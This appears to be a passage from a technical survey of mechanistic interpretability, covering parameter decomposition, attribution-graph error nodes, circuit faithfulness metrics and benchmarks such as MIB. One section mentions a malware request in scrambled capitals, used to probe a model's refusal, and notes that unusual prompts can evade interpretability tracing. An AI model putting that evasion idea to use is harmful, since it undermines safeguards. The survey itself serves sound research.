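These checks make it unlikely that the subcomponents are accidents of a particular training run, but they can't rule out an error that every run shares, since all the runs used the same losses and nearly the same data.

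### A submodel for CSS

The largest target was the CSS code in the model's training data. Vigouroux and Sharkey allowed 6,584 subcomponents for it across the four layers, about a sixth as many as in the full decomposition, which explains much of the reduction in computation. The method used 1,638 of them, and on average about 90 were important at each token position. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that this smaller decomposition reconstructed the model's output at least as accurately as the full one.

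They then ran the model with only the 1,638 subcomponents and no Delta component. On CSS, the KL divergence from the original model was about 0.6. On every other language they tested, it was at least 2, and the submodel tended to repeat a single token, such as "the" in English or "count" in Python. The subcomponents are therefore specific to CSS in that they can't do much else. But a divergence of 0.6 is still substantial. It would be 0.6 if the submodel cut the probability of every token with nonzero probability under the original model by 45% and moved that probability to tokens with zero probability under the original.

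Removing CSS from the model is harder than extracting it, because many of the 1,638 subcomponents also work on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely on anything else, then inspected them by hand. One helps predict units such as "px" after a number. Another is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so it must depend on some signal of which language the text is in. Ablating such a subcomponent made the model worse at CSS and left its performance on the other languages unchanged. This is good evidence that individual subcomponents are local, but removing the model's ability to write CSS while keeping everything else would be a much stronger result.

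### Erasing and swapping two completions

Vigouroux and Sharkey did remove a complete but tiny ability from a larger model, which has 12 layers and 85 million non-embedding parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small. Decomposing it on the numpy and pandas prompts gave 248 subcomponents. Some mattered only for "np", some only for "pd" and some for both. Ablating those specific to one prompt erased that prompt's completion and barely changed the model's predictions on other text (KL divergence below 0.01).

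They also tried to make the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". A subcomponent reads along V and writes along U, so swapping the U vectors of a numpy subcomponent and a pandas one should swap their effects. The swapped vectors also need rescaling. If V · x is 2 for the numpy subcomponent on its own prompt and 4 for the pandas subcomponent on its own prompt, the pandas U vector must be doubled to have its usual strength on the numpy prompt.

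Vigouroux and Sharkey chose two pairs of subcomponents to edit in one layer, one pair in the attention value matrix and one in the MLP's output matrix. The edited model made the swapped completions, even in the middle of ordinary code. The KL divergence stayed below 0.1 on most other tokens, including those where the model predicts "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

This is the strongest evidence that the method finds real mechanisms. Training never rewarded subcomponents for working after a swap, and Vigouroux and Sharkey tried no other pairs. There would be no particular reason to expect subcomponents that merely gave the right outputs to pass this test. But Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short, memorised sequences with distinctive tokens are an easy case, and that editing knowledge about the world will probably take more work.

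These experiments don't show whether editing subcomponents is better than ordinary fine-tuning. Comparisons between two edits based on the full VPD decomposition and LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weight matrices, give some idea. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. With 947 training examples, LoRA did this with fewer side effects than the hand edit. With only 10, LoRA had fewer side effects on the surrounding text but more on text in general. They had also picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents just for emoticons.

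*Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition* (2026) made the other edit, which was meant to destroy the same model's ability to predict German. It trained a single number, the strength of one subcomponent that had been automatically labelled as German. About four German tokens were enough to reduce the model to chance on German with little damage to English, while LoRA needed 32. The edit also spared French and Spanish, although the training data for preserving other abilities contained only English. LoRA often damaged both. However, the edit harmed Italian, and closer inspection showed that the subcomponent was not purely German. The comparison with LoRA also gives the edit an advantage, because the decomposition had already used plenty of German text.

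### Why narrow targets give merged pieces

Even with ordinary text, the method can merge mechanisms that always act together on the target inputs, as the 2 × 2 matrix shows. Suppose the target input is always (1, 1), so the right output is (2, 3). A single subcomponent with U = (2, 3) and V = (1, 0) produces this output, and the Delta component, with rows (0, 0) and (−3, 3), contributes nothing. On e₁ alone, the Delta component subtracts the unwanted 3 from the second output. On e₂ alone, the subcomponent outputs zero and the Delta component gives the right answer. All the outputs are correct, and the penalty is lower than with two separate subcomponents. But the subcomponent uses the first input to produce both outputs, while W uses it only for the first output.

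A researcher can avoid this merge by including inputs where only one of the two numbers is present. The target data has to be varied enough to separate the mechanisms of interest but narrow enough to leave out the rest, and the researcher has to choose it without knowing in advance what the mechanisms are. Bushnaq and colleagues note a milder form of this problem in full decompositions, which would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer if the model uses them all on every token.

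A targeted subcomponent may also be only part of a larger mechanism, as with the identity matrix, so erasing it may leave the rest of the mechanism working on other inputs. This is useful for a narrow edit but risky for anyone who wants to remove a whole ability. Vigouroux and Sharkey also raise the concern that if the model has two mechanisms that do the same job, the penalty may keep one and push the other into the Delta component.

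### Larger models

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Later results for VPD itself were less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to single matrices in three larger models and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

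ASPD also uses rank-one pieces, but it learns them together with a sparse autoencoder, so each piece is active exactly when one learned feature is active. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they decompose, whereas VPD trains its pieces mostly on changes in the model's final output.

Cao and colleagues tested whether the pieces were interpretable by giving a language model four passages on which a piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asking it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20. They also removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature and measured how far the change was confined to that feature, compared with removing random pieces. A ratio of 1 means the change was no more confined than when random pieces were removed.

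| Matrix | Odd one out: ASPD | Odd one out: VPD | Edit ratio: ASPD | Edit ratio: VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.37 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.20 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.22 | 6.7 | 0.9 |

VPD was at or near chance on both of the larger models. Also training it to reproduce the matrix's own output barely helped. Vigouroux and Sharkey's method also learns from the final output, so it could have the same difficulty, although a narrow target is an easier problem.

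ASPD reaches larger models partly because it doesn't require the pieces to sum to the original matrix and doesn't test whether unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues left out both requirements because they had mixed or harmful effects on the scores. But those requirements rule out a lookup table, and the scoring doesn't test for one. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their approach, so ASPD may share some of the transcoder's weaknesses.

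They checked ASPD against a known circuit by decomposing all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 pieces and looking at the heads that complete the Mary-and-John sentences. Pieces in duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 were among the strongest inputs to S-inhibition head 8.6, which matches the known circuit. Removing one pair of pieces from head 8.6 largely suppressed its usual attention pattern. However, some pieces were still too general. One in head 5.5 responds to a token that follows any name, but the task depends on which name it was.

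These ASPD decompositions all use general text, so they don't test whether restricting the inputs would help in models of this size. Vigouroux and Sharkey's 12-layer model has about 1% as many parameters as Qwen-3-8B, and they warn that scaling up may bring unforeseen problems.

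## Finding out what the catch-all has absorbed

Researchers testing an explanation can remove the part of the model it leaves unexplained, hold that part at a fixed value, or leave it running. The same explanation can look good or bad depending on which they choose.

### What happens to the remainder during a test

| Method | Unexplained part | What researchers do with it during a test |
|---|---|---|
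| Circuit of heads, neurons or edges | Everything outside the circuit | Replace it with zeros, averages or values from another input |
| Circuit search limited to some kinds of unit | The other kinds, such as MLP layers | Leave them running |
| Sparse feature circuit | Whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct | Keep the error terms inside the circuit active and replace the others with averages |
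| Attribution graph | Error nodes | Hold them at their values on that prompt |
| Targeted parameter decomposition | Delta component | Reduce it by any amount on target inputs and leave it fully on for ordinary text |

A remainder that is still running responds to the input, so it can contribute any share of the measured output. Suppose a circuit of attention heads matches the full model's logit difference of 3.5 while all the MLP layers are running. The score is the same whether the heads account for all of the 3.5 or for only 0.5, with the MLP layers adding the rest.

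A frozen remainder keeps its value from the original run, even when earlier parts of the network change. Suppose an MLP layer adds 3.0 to the answer's logit, and the transcoder features account for only 0.2 of this. The error node supplies the other 2.8, so the output matches exactly. If a researcher then ablates an earlier feature, the layer's contribution in the real model might fall from 3.0 to 1.5. In the graph, the 2.8 is constant, so the contribution falls by only 0.2 even if the transcoder features switch off completely.

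An attribution graph holds attention fixed and has no node for what this leaves out, so a graph could be incomplete even if it had no error nodes.

Even removing the remainder may not remove all of its effect. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* considers a part of the network that has the same nonzero output on every target input. Replacing that output with the part's output on another target input changes nothing, so the part still contributes to the result, and its contribution is attributed to the circuit.

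The strictest rule on target inputs applies to the Delta component, so the explanation can't depend on it. But Delta may still contain a second mechanism that does the same job as the one in the explanation.

### Two scores for attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the definitions in *Cross-Layer TopK*. Both scores use the same unsigned, scaled edges as pruning does.

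The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that comes from input tokens. Every path to the output starts at a token or an error node, so the rest comes from error nodes.

The *completeness score* gives partial credit. For each feature, and for the output, let f be the share of its input that comes from tokens and features rather than from errors. The score is the weighted average

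completeness = Σ w_v f_v / Σ w_v,

where w_v is the influence of node v on the output, and the output itself has a weight of 1.

Suppose the output gets 0.7 of its input from a feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature gets 0.8 of its input from a token and 0.2 from another error node. The only path from the token to the output has a strength of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which is the replacement score. The errors supply the other 0.44: 0.3 directly and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 through the feature. For the completeness score, the output has f = 0.7 and a weight of 1, and the feature has f = 0.8 and a weight of 0.7, so the score is (0.7 + 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.7) = 1.26 / 1.7, or about 0.74.

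The two scores move further apart as chains get longer. If every node in a chain gets 90% of its input from the node before it, completeness is 0.9 at any length, but the replacement score falls to 0.81 after two links and 0.59 after five.

This probably explains a contrast that Ameisen and colleagues report for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". Switching from cross-layer transcoders to a separate transcoder for each layer barely changes the graph's completeness score, from 0.80 to 0.78, but lowers its replacement score from 0.61 to 0.37. Graphs from per-layer transcoders have longer paths, so errors can enter at more points. Even in the cross-layer graph, 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes.

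Scores for a larger and newer model are similar. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues trained averaged 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness over 100 prompts. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Those models are much smaller, and Zhuo and colleagues left out prompts whose next token was easy to guess, so the figures are not directly comparable.

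### What a high score can miss

A high replacement score means that errors supply little of the influence, but it doesn't mean that anyone understands the features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) built attribution graphs from a model's own neurons. They note that keeping every neuron would give a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph would have no error but far too many nodes to interpret.

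Zhuo and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. Of the four transcoders they compared, the one with the worst reconstruction had the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 or fewer for the others. Replacement scores are therefore most informative when the graphs have similar numbers of active features.

Ignoring the signs of the edges can also make an error look less important than it is. Suppose a node receives +5 from one feature, −4 from another and +0.5 from an error node. The error's share of the absolute total is 0.5 / 9.5, or about 5%. But the features mostly cancel, so the node's net input is 1.5, and the error supplies a third of it.

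Pruning adds to the unexplained part, so Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", completeness falls from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the default 55 and 0.58 with 27.

The simplified diagrams that researchers draw by hand contain even less. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score theirs, because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. The website Neuronpedia does score such diagrams. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), its score counts only influence that passes through features the user has grouped.

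### The scrambled malware request

A good average score doesn't help much if the graph for a particular prompt consists mostly of error nodes. This happened with the malware request in scrambled capitals, which asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for an office macro that would search for passwords. The graph shows features related to refusal at the end of the prompt, but almost only error nodes on the scrambled words. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the refusal back any further.

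They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical text. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* also warns that error nodes often have a substantial influence on complex, rare or unusual prompts, even though the graphs look like full explanations. This is a serious limitation for safety research, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

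### Removing the error terms

With sparse feature circuits, researchers can test more directly how much the errors matter by removing the error terms from the circuit and running what is left. Marks and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be. Removing only the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. This is probably because the residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have computed, so all the later layers lose whatever an autoencoder misses there.

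Marks and colleagues also ran the opposite test, removing parts of the circuit and keeping the rest of the model. Ablating just a few of the circuit's features eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the error terms in place. The error terms therefore aren't enough to do the task, although the features can't do it well without them.

The errors' contribution is harder to determine. They may carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural, or removing them from every layer may push the later layers' inputs so far from their normal values that the model would fail at almost any task. To test this, one could keep all the features, remove only the errors, and compare the damage on subject-verb agreement with the damage on ordinary text. Testing the same circuits on an unrelated task wouldn't settle the question, because they leave out the features that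 the other task needs.

Some error terms remain in the circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted. Since nobody can read an error term directly, they labelled each one by its position among the features, and left it unlabelled where its position was ambiguous. Their scores also cover only the last two thirds of each circuit, because units in the early layers respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words from the ones used to find the circuits.

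### Testing for duplicates in the Delta component

A model can have a spare mechanism that does the same job as another, like the backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested whether the Delta component had absorbed any spare mechanisms.

Suppose two mechanisms each add 6 to the right token's logit, and the only other token has a logit of 0. The right token's probability is 99.999% with both mechanisms and 99.75% with one. Either mechanism alone reproduces the output almost perfectly, so the penalty on causal importance favours keeping one and leaving the other in the Delta component. If someone then ablates the known mechanism to erase the behaviour, the model will still give the right answer.

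Vigouroux and Sharkey look for such duplicates by ablating each subcomponent twice, once in the full model and once in the bare circuit, which contains only the active subcomponents. Each time, they measure how much the ablation increases the KL divergence from the original output, averaged over the inputs on which that subcomponent is active. In the example, ablating the known mechanism in the full model increases the divergence by only about 0.002, because the duplicate is still there. In the bare circuit, the same ablation leaves both tokens with a logit of 0, and the divergence rises by about 0.69. They flag a subcomponent if the increase is below 0.1 in the full model and above 0.2 in the bare circuit.

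To check that the test works, they trained a small model that was certain to have duplicates. It reads a number from 1 to 15 and copies it to the next position. During training, they switched off each of its two attention layers at random, but never both at once, so each layer had to learn to do the copying alone. They then decomposed the model, which left duplicates in the Delta component, and the test flagged many of the attention subcomponents.

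The test also flagged some subcomponents in the CSS decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey regard this as preliminary evidence that the model uses more for CSS than the 1,638 subcomponents. They found no such evidence in the 12-layer model's decomposition for "import numpy as" and "import pandas as".

These results are hard to generalise because the test flags a subcomponent only if ablating it does almost no damage in the full model but measurable damage in the bare circuit. The first condition requires the duplicate to compensate almost completely, so the test misses a duplicate that makes up for only half of the loss. Larger disruptions also make the two divergences hard to compare. In the numpy case, ablations often did more damage in the full model than in the bare circuit. The second condition rules out subcomponents with small effects. Only a small fraction of subcomponents meet both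 conditions, so the number of flags doesn't show how much is missing.

The lack of flags in the numpy and pandas case is therefore weak evidence by itself. The erasure experiment on the same model is more convincing, because with a full duplicate in the Delta component, the model would still have produced the completion after the erasure.

### Signs that the remainder is doing the work

The size of the reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and trained a linear correction to the result. This method matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately. Conversely, a small error may change the output a lot if later layers depend on it.

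A prompt's replacement score is more useful when compared with typical scores for the same transcoder. If most prompts score about 0.6 and this one scores 0.2, the graph is probably missing the main mechanism. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) similarly warn about graphs in which much of the influence starts at error nodes. Large error nodes are a worse sign on the words that determine the answer than on punctuation.

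If a feature has a large influence in the graph but setting it to zero barely changes the answer, something outside the explanation may be carrying the same signal. This may be one reason Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features well below zero to change an answer.

The most demanding check of an attribution graph is to run the full replacement model, which has no error nodes, on the same prompt. If the model gives the same answer with similar confidence, the features are enough to produce that answer. A different answer is harder to interpret, because errors compound from layer to layer. Restoring the errors one layer at a time would show which of them the answer depends on.

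## Testing whether the circuit is faithful

Researchers most often test a circuit by running it on its own and comparing its output with the full model's. A circuit can pass this test and still leave out parts that the model uses, include parts that do nothing, or reach the answer by different steps from the model's, so each of these faults needs its own test.

### Scores for a circuit

Let m(S) be the average logit difference when only the parts in S run normally and every other part gets a replacement value. N is the whole network, C is the circuit, and ∅ means that no part runs normally. The usual measure of whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour is *normalised faithfulness*:

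faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Suppose the circuit has a logit difference of 2.7, the full model 3.0 and the fully corrupted model 0.5. The score is (2.7 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 2.2 / 2.5 = 0.88. It would be different with another baseline:

| Baseline m(∅) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| −3.0 (the corrupted prompt reverses the answer) | 5.7 / 6.0 = 0.95 |
| 0 | 2.7 / 3.0 = 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 / 2.5 = 0.88 |
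| 2.0 (the corruption removes little) | 0.7 / 1.0 = 0.70 |

The circuit falls 0.3 short of the full model in every row, and only the denominator changes. In practice, a different corruption would also change the circuit's 2.7, because its parts would receive different inputs.

*Necessity* is the reverse test. The researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running:

necessity = (m(N) − m(N without C)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

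If removing the circuit lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 1.0, necessity is 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8, and the rest of the model can still produce a fifth of the behaviour. Khadka ran this test on seven tasks that the pruning policy had not trained on, and the model lost almost all of the behaviour each time. Khadka also replaced each circuit with the same number of random edges, and faithfulness fell to 0.00 on all seven tasks. This comparison is easy to pass, because a few hundred random edges out of 32,000 will almost always miss something essential.

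Sufficiency and necessity can both mislead when the model has spare parts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical subcircuits, A and B, either of which can do the whole task. A alone gets a perfect faithfulness score, although the model uses both. Their *completeness* test removes the same set of parts, K, from the circuit and from the model, and compares what is left:

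incompleteness = |m(C without K) − m(N without K)|, which should be small for every K inside C.

If the proposed circuit is A and K is also A, removing K leaves nothing in the circuit but leaves B in the model. With a full logit difference of 3.0 and a baseline of 0, the gap between the model and the circuit is 3.0.

There are too many possible sets K to try them all, so the result depends on the search method. For the Mary-and-John circuit, random sets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, produced only small gaps. Wang and colleagues found the gap of 3.09, 87% of the model's logit difference, only when they built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. Most of the sets they found this way mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

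*Minimality* tests whether every part belongs in the circuit. For each part v, there should be some set K for which removing v as well makes a clear difference:

minimality of v = |m(C without K) − m(C without K and v)|.

The test removes the set K first because parts of a circuit can be redundant. If A and B are redundant and the circuit contains both, removing one part of A changes nothing until B is removed too. Every head in the Mary-and-John circuit passed the test, but the smallest effects were about 1% of the model's logit difference.

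### How the test affects the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* how much faithfulness scores depend on details that papers often treated as minor. They listed six choices that define an ablation test, including the replacement value, whether to ablate whole units or edges, and whether to treat token positions separately. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

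They then retested the Mary-and-John circuit, which had originally scored 87%. The score rose substantially when they ablated edges instead of whole heads, and the median was well over 100% when they kept to the circuit's token positions. Ignoring those positions lowered the score, as did using values from other prompts instead of averages.

The faithfulness score also depended on whether the percentage was calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5 / 2.5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matched the model on average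 but not on many single prompts.

They also argued that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with zeros tests whether the circuit can determine that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences supplies that information, so it tests only whether the circuit chooses the right name.

Later researchers tried to standardize the test. Li and Janson's optimal constants provided a replacement value with a clear justification, and benchmarks set one procedure for everyone. But scores still depend on which replacement values are used. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same Mary-and-John circuit at 0.956 with averages, 0.906 with optimal constants and 0.644 with values from other prompts. Circuits from Edge Pruning scored 1.49, 0.97 and 1.00 on the same three tests.

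### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small picked the wrong name on only 225 of the 26,000 prompts in one Mary-and-John set. A circuit that always picked the right name would agree with the model on more than 99% of these prompts without explaining any of the model's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. When everything outside the circuit was replaced with average values, the manual circuit and three automatically found ones gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it gets right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it gets wrong. The automatic methods all selected circuits to match the model's output distribution, so their objective did not favour correct answers over the model's wrong ones.

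The rarity of mistakes can't fully explain this gap. On a set of hard science questions, Gemma-2 was wrong on 38% of the examples that the researchers used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the edges still reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Part of the difference comes from answers that the model only narrowly preferred, which any small disturbance can change. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that Llama 3.1 had given with similar confidence on the same kind of question, the gap disappeared, though it remained for the Mary-and-John circuits.

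Most of the GPT-2 small mistakes that the manual circuit failed to reproduce came from heads it leaves out. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit raised its agreement with the model on new mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1%, and agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit may describe well how the model succeeds at the task, but it explains little about why the model sometimes fails.

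### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Researchers also use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the scores rank them correctly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on 14 tasks. Four use pretrained language models with previously published circuits: the Mary-and-John task, completing a year, Python documentation and acronyms. The other ten use small models trained to follow a known circuit.

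Geng and colleagues compare pairs of circuits of the same size. They use 100 prompts to score each circuit's faithfulness, based on the KL divergence from the full model. On another 100 prompts, they measure how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model or, when the answer is a year, a valid completion. This second test always replaces the excluded parts with values from other prompts. They count a pair as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the second test.

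They first made the circuits without a discovery method, by swapping randomly chosen parts of a published or known circuit for parts outside it. The swaps ranged from a single part to 75% of the circuit. When both tests used values from other prompts, faithfulness misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of the pairs, depending on the task. When they calculated faithfulness with zeros instead, the misranking rate for the task of completing a year rose from 4.4% to 53.4%.

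They then compared circuits from four discovery methods, each run from 30 random seeds. For the four tasks in pretrained models, the table gives the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked and, in brackets, the average loss in percentage points from following the score in those pairs.

| Discovery method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
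| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Learned edge masks | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

The largest loss, 11.75 points, applies only to learned masks scored with zeros. Most of the other losses are small. The second test runs each of its 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so a loss of 0.87 points amounts to fewer than three answers out of 300. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because KL divergence compares whole distributions and the second test counts only answers. But scoring with the logit difference or a difference in probabilities gave similar rates, so the problem isn't specific to KL divergence.

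Geng and colleagues call this an *objective-level recovery gap*, meaning that a better search can't help if the score it uses ranks the worse circuit higher. They say the gap arises because replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it. Some circuits work better than others with those unusual inputs, whether or not they are closer to what the model does.

To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the excluded connections to their normal values, without changing either circuit. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that also corrected the ranking on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations for each pair, so the result is good evidence that replacement values can cause a misranking, but it doesn't show how often those values are the main cause.

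For now, a small lead in faithfulness is a weak reason to prefer one circuit, especially if the lead depends on zeros.

### Searching for the most damaging ablation

All the sufficiency tests so far replace everything outside the circuit at once. Parameter decomposition allows a stricter test. VPD searches for the most harmful combination of full or partial ablations, and this search can also be used to check the finished decomposition.

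Bushnaq and colleagues ran this search on their VPD decomposition of the four-layer model:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, giving all 50,277 tokens in the model's vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most ln 50,277, or 10.8. After 160 steps, the output is therefore much worse than a uniform guess, even though the search could only weaken pieces that the decomposition had marked as unnecessary.

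An example with angle brackets shows why partial ablations matter. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the pieces that write the attention output of the first middle layer (layer 1, counting from zero) at "v" lowers this to 0.015, so the model clearly needs them. Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same pieces from a circuit of 158 subcomponents. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the probability of ">" stayed close to 1, so the pieces looked irrelevant. When an adversarial search could partly switch the outside pieces back on, the probability fell to 0.021, much as it had in the full model. The circuit needs the removed pieces to overcome competing predictions, but the ordinary test had switched off the sources of those predictions.

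Bushnaq and colleagues report poor robustness for their own decomposition, but argue that complete robustness may not be desirable. A search can combine tiny, accidental effects from many unused pieces until the output changes, and in a toy example this rules out a decomposition they consider correct. They suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that someone would realistically make, on the inputs that person cares about. They admit that this answer is not fully satisfying, and expect that a better decomposition could be much more robust than theirs.

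Their standard makes sense for someone who plans a particular edit and can test the ablations it involves. It is harder to apply to the claim that a circuit is complete, since nobody knows beforehand which combinations matter. Anyone who claims robustness should at least report the number of search steps, because increasing it from 20 to 160 raised the divergence about thirtyfold here.

### Models with a known circuit

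*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Researchers therefore build models with known circuits to check their results against. They write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and a compiler called Tracr converts the program into weights.

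Compiled weights don't look like trained ones, so a second method trains a new transformer to follow the same steps with more natural weights. The ten small models in Geng and colleagues' study come from InterpBench, a collection of models made this way. The training can fail, and *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, which applied it to 30 further programs, kept only the 8 models that passed its check.

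Even when the circuit is known, the result of a faithfulness test can depend on the type of ablation. For example, one compiled program outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges gives an attention head only the position of each token. The model needs this information, so setting the edge to zero breaks the program. But the positions are the same for every input, so replacing the edge's value with its value from another input changes nothing.

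Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the correct circuit but searched with values from other inputs, and all the methods they tested appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues removed this mismatch and had every method score edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

A high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is the known one. On all ten InterpBench tasks in Geng and colleagues' study, EAP-IG circuits gave the full model's answer, on average, at least as often as the known circuit did. On one task, the EAP-IG average was 100% and the known circuit's figure was 97.8%. A researcher who ranked the circuits by agreement alone would have preferred a different circuit to the one the model's designers built in.

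Researchers can test every subcircuit in a very small network. A network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained to compute XOR (which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1), has several subcircuits that are right on all four inputs. Some of them use different neurons, so they can't all be the one correct explanation. Adding noise or using larger input values separates some candidates, but their ranking can change from one test to the next.

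### The MIB benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which *MIB* (2025) introduced, gives researchers a common test for circuits in ordinary models. It covers models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that include the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. A method has to supply circuits of several sizes, so that it can't win by choosing a convenient one. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a fraction k of the edges, the two scores are

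CPR is the integral of f(k) from k = 0 to k = 1, and CMD is the integral of |1 − f(k)| over the same range.

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0. Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1.0 at every size and another's have 1.5. The second method has the better CPR, 1.5 to 1.0, because its circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the model does. The first has the better CMD, 0 to 0.5, because its circuits match the model. CMD is therefore the better score for explaining a model, while CPR is more useful for finding the parts that help with a task.

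*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a public competition on the benchmark. On the Mary-and-John task in Llama 3.1, EAP-IG had a CMD of 0.01, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. On the hard science questions, EAP-IG scored 0.22, and plain EAP did slightly better with 0.18. One team resampled the data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 it scored 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09. Another team averaged the scores from four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the highest reported for that task and model.

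*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding parts that work against the right answer. For example, a small circuit that includes the negative name movers may have a low logit difference even though those heads do affect the output. This is a fair objection to using CMD to judge a ranking of parts, but such a circuit does reproduce the model's behaviour poorly at that size.

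The choice between CPR and CMD still decides which method ranks higher. *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compared a new method, JuntaLearner, with the existing MAttr on 12 combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits performed better than the full model. JuntaLearner had a much lower (better) CMD, averaging about 0.24 compared with 0.92 for MAttr.

### Random circuits and random networks

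A faithfulness score of 0.88 is hard to interpret without knowing what other circuits would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) uses a statistical test to determine whether the data are strong enough to reject a null hypothesis, such as "the circuit is less faithful than 90% of random circuits". It also gives formal tests for whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, contains everything critical to it and has no unnecessary parts. Random circuits are easy to beat, so it would be more informative to compare the circuit with versions that differ in only a few parts, as Geng and colleagues did. Software such as *CircuitKIT* (2026), which combines 13 discovery methods with six diagnostics and matched baselines, makes these comparisons easier.

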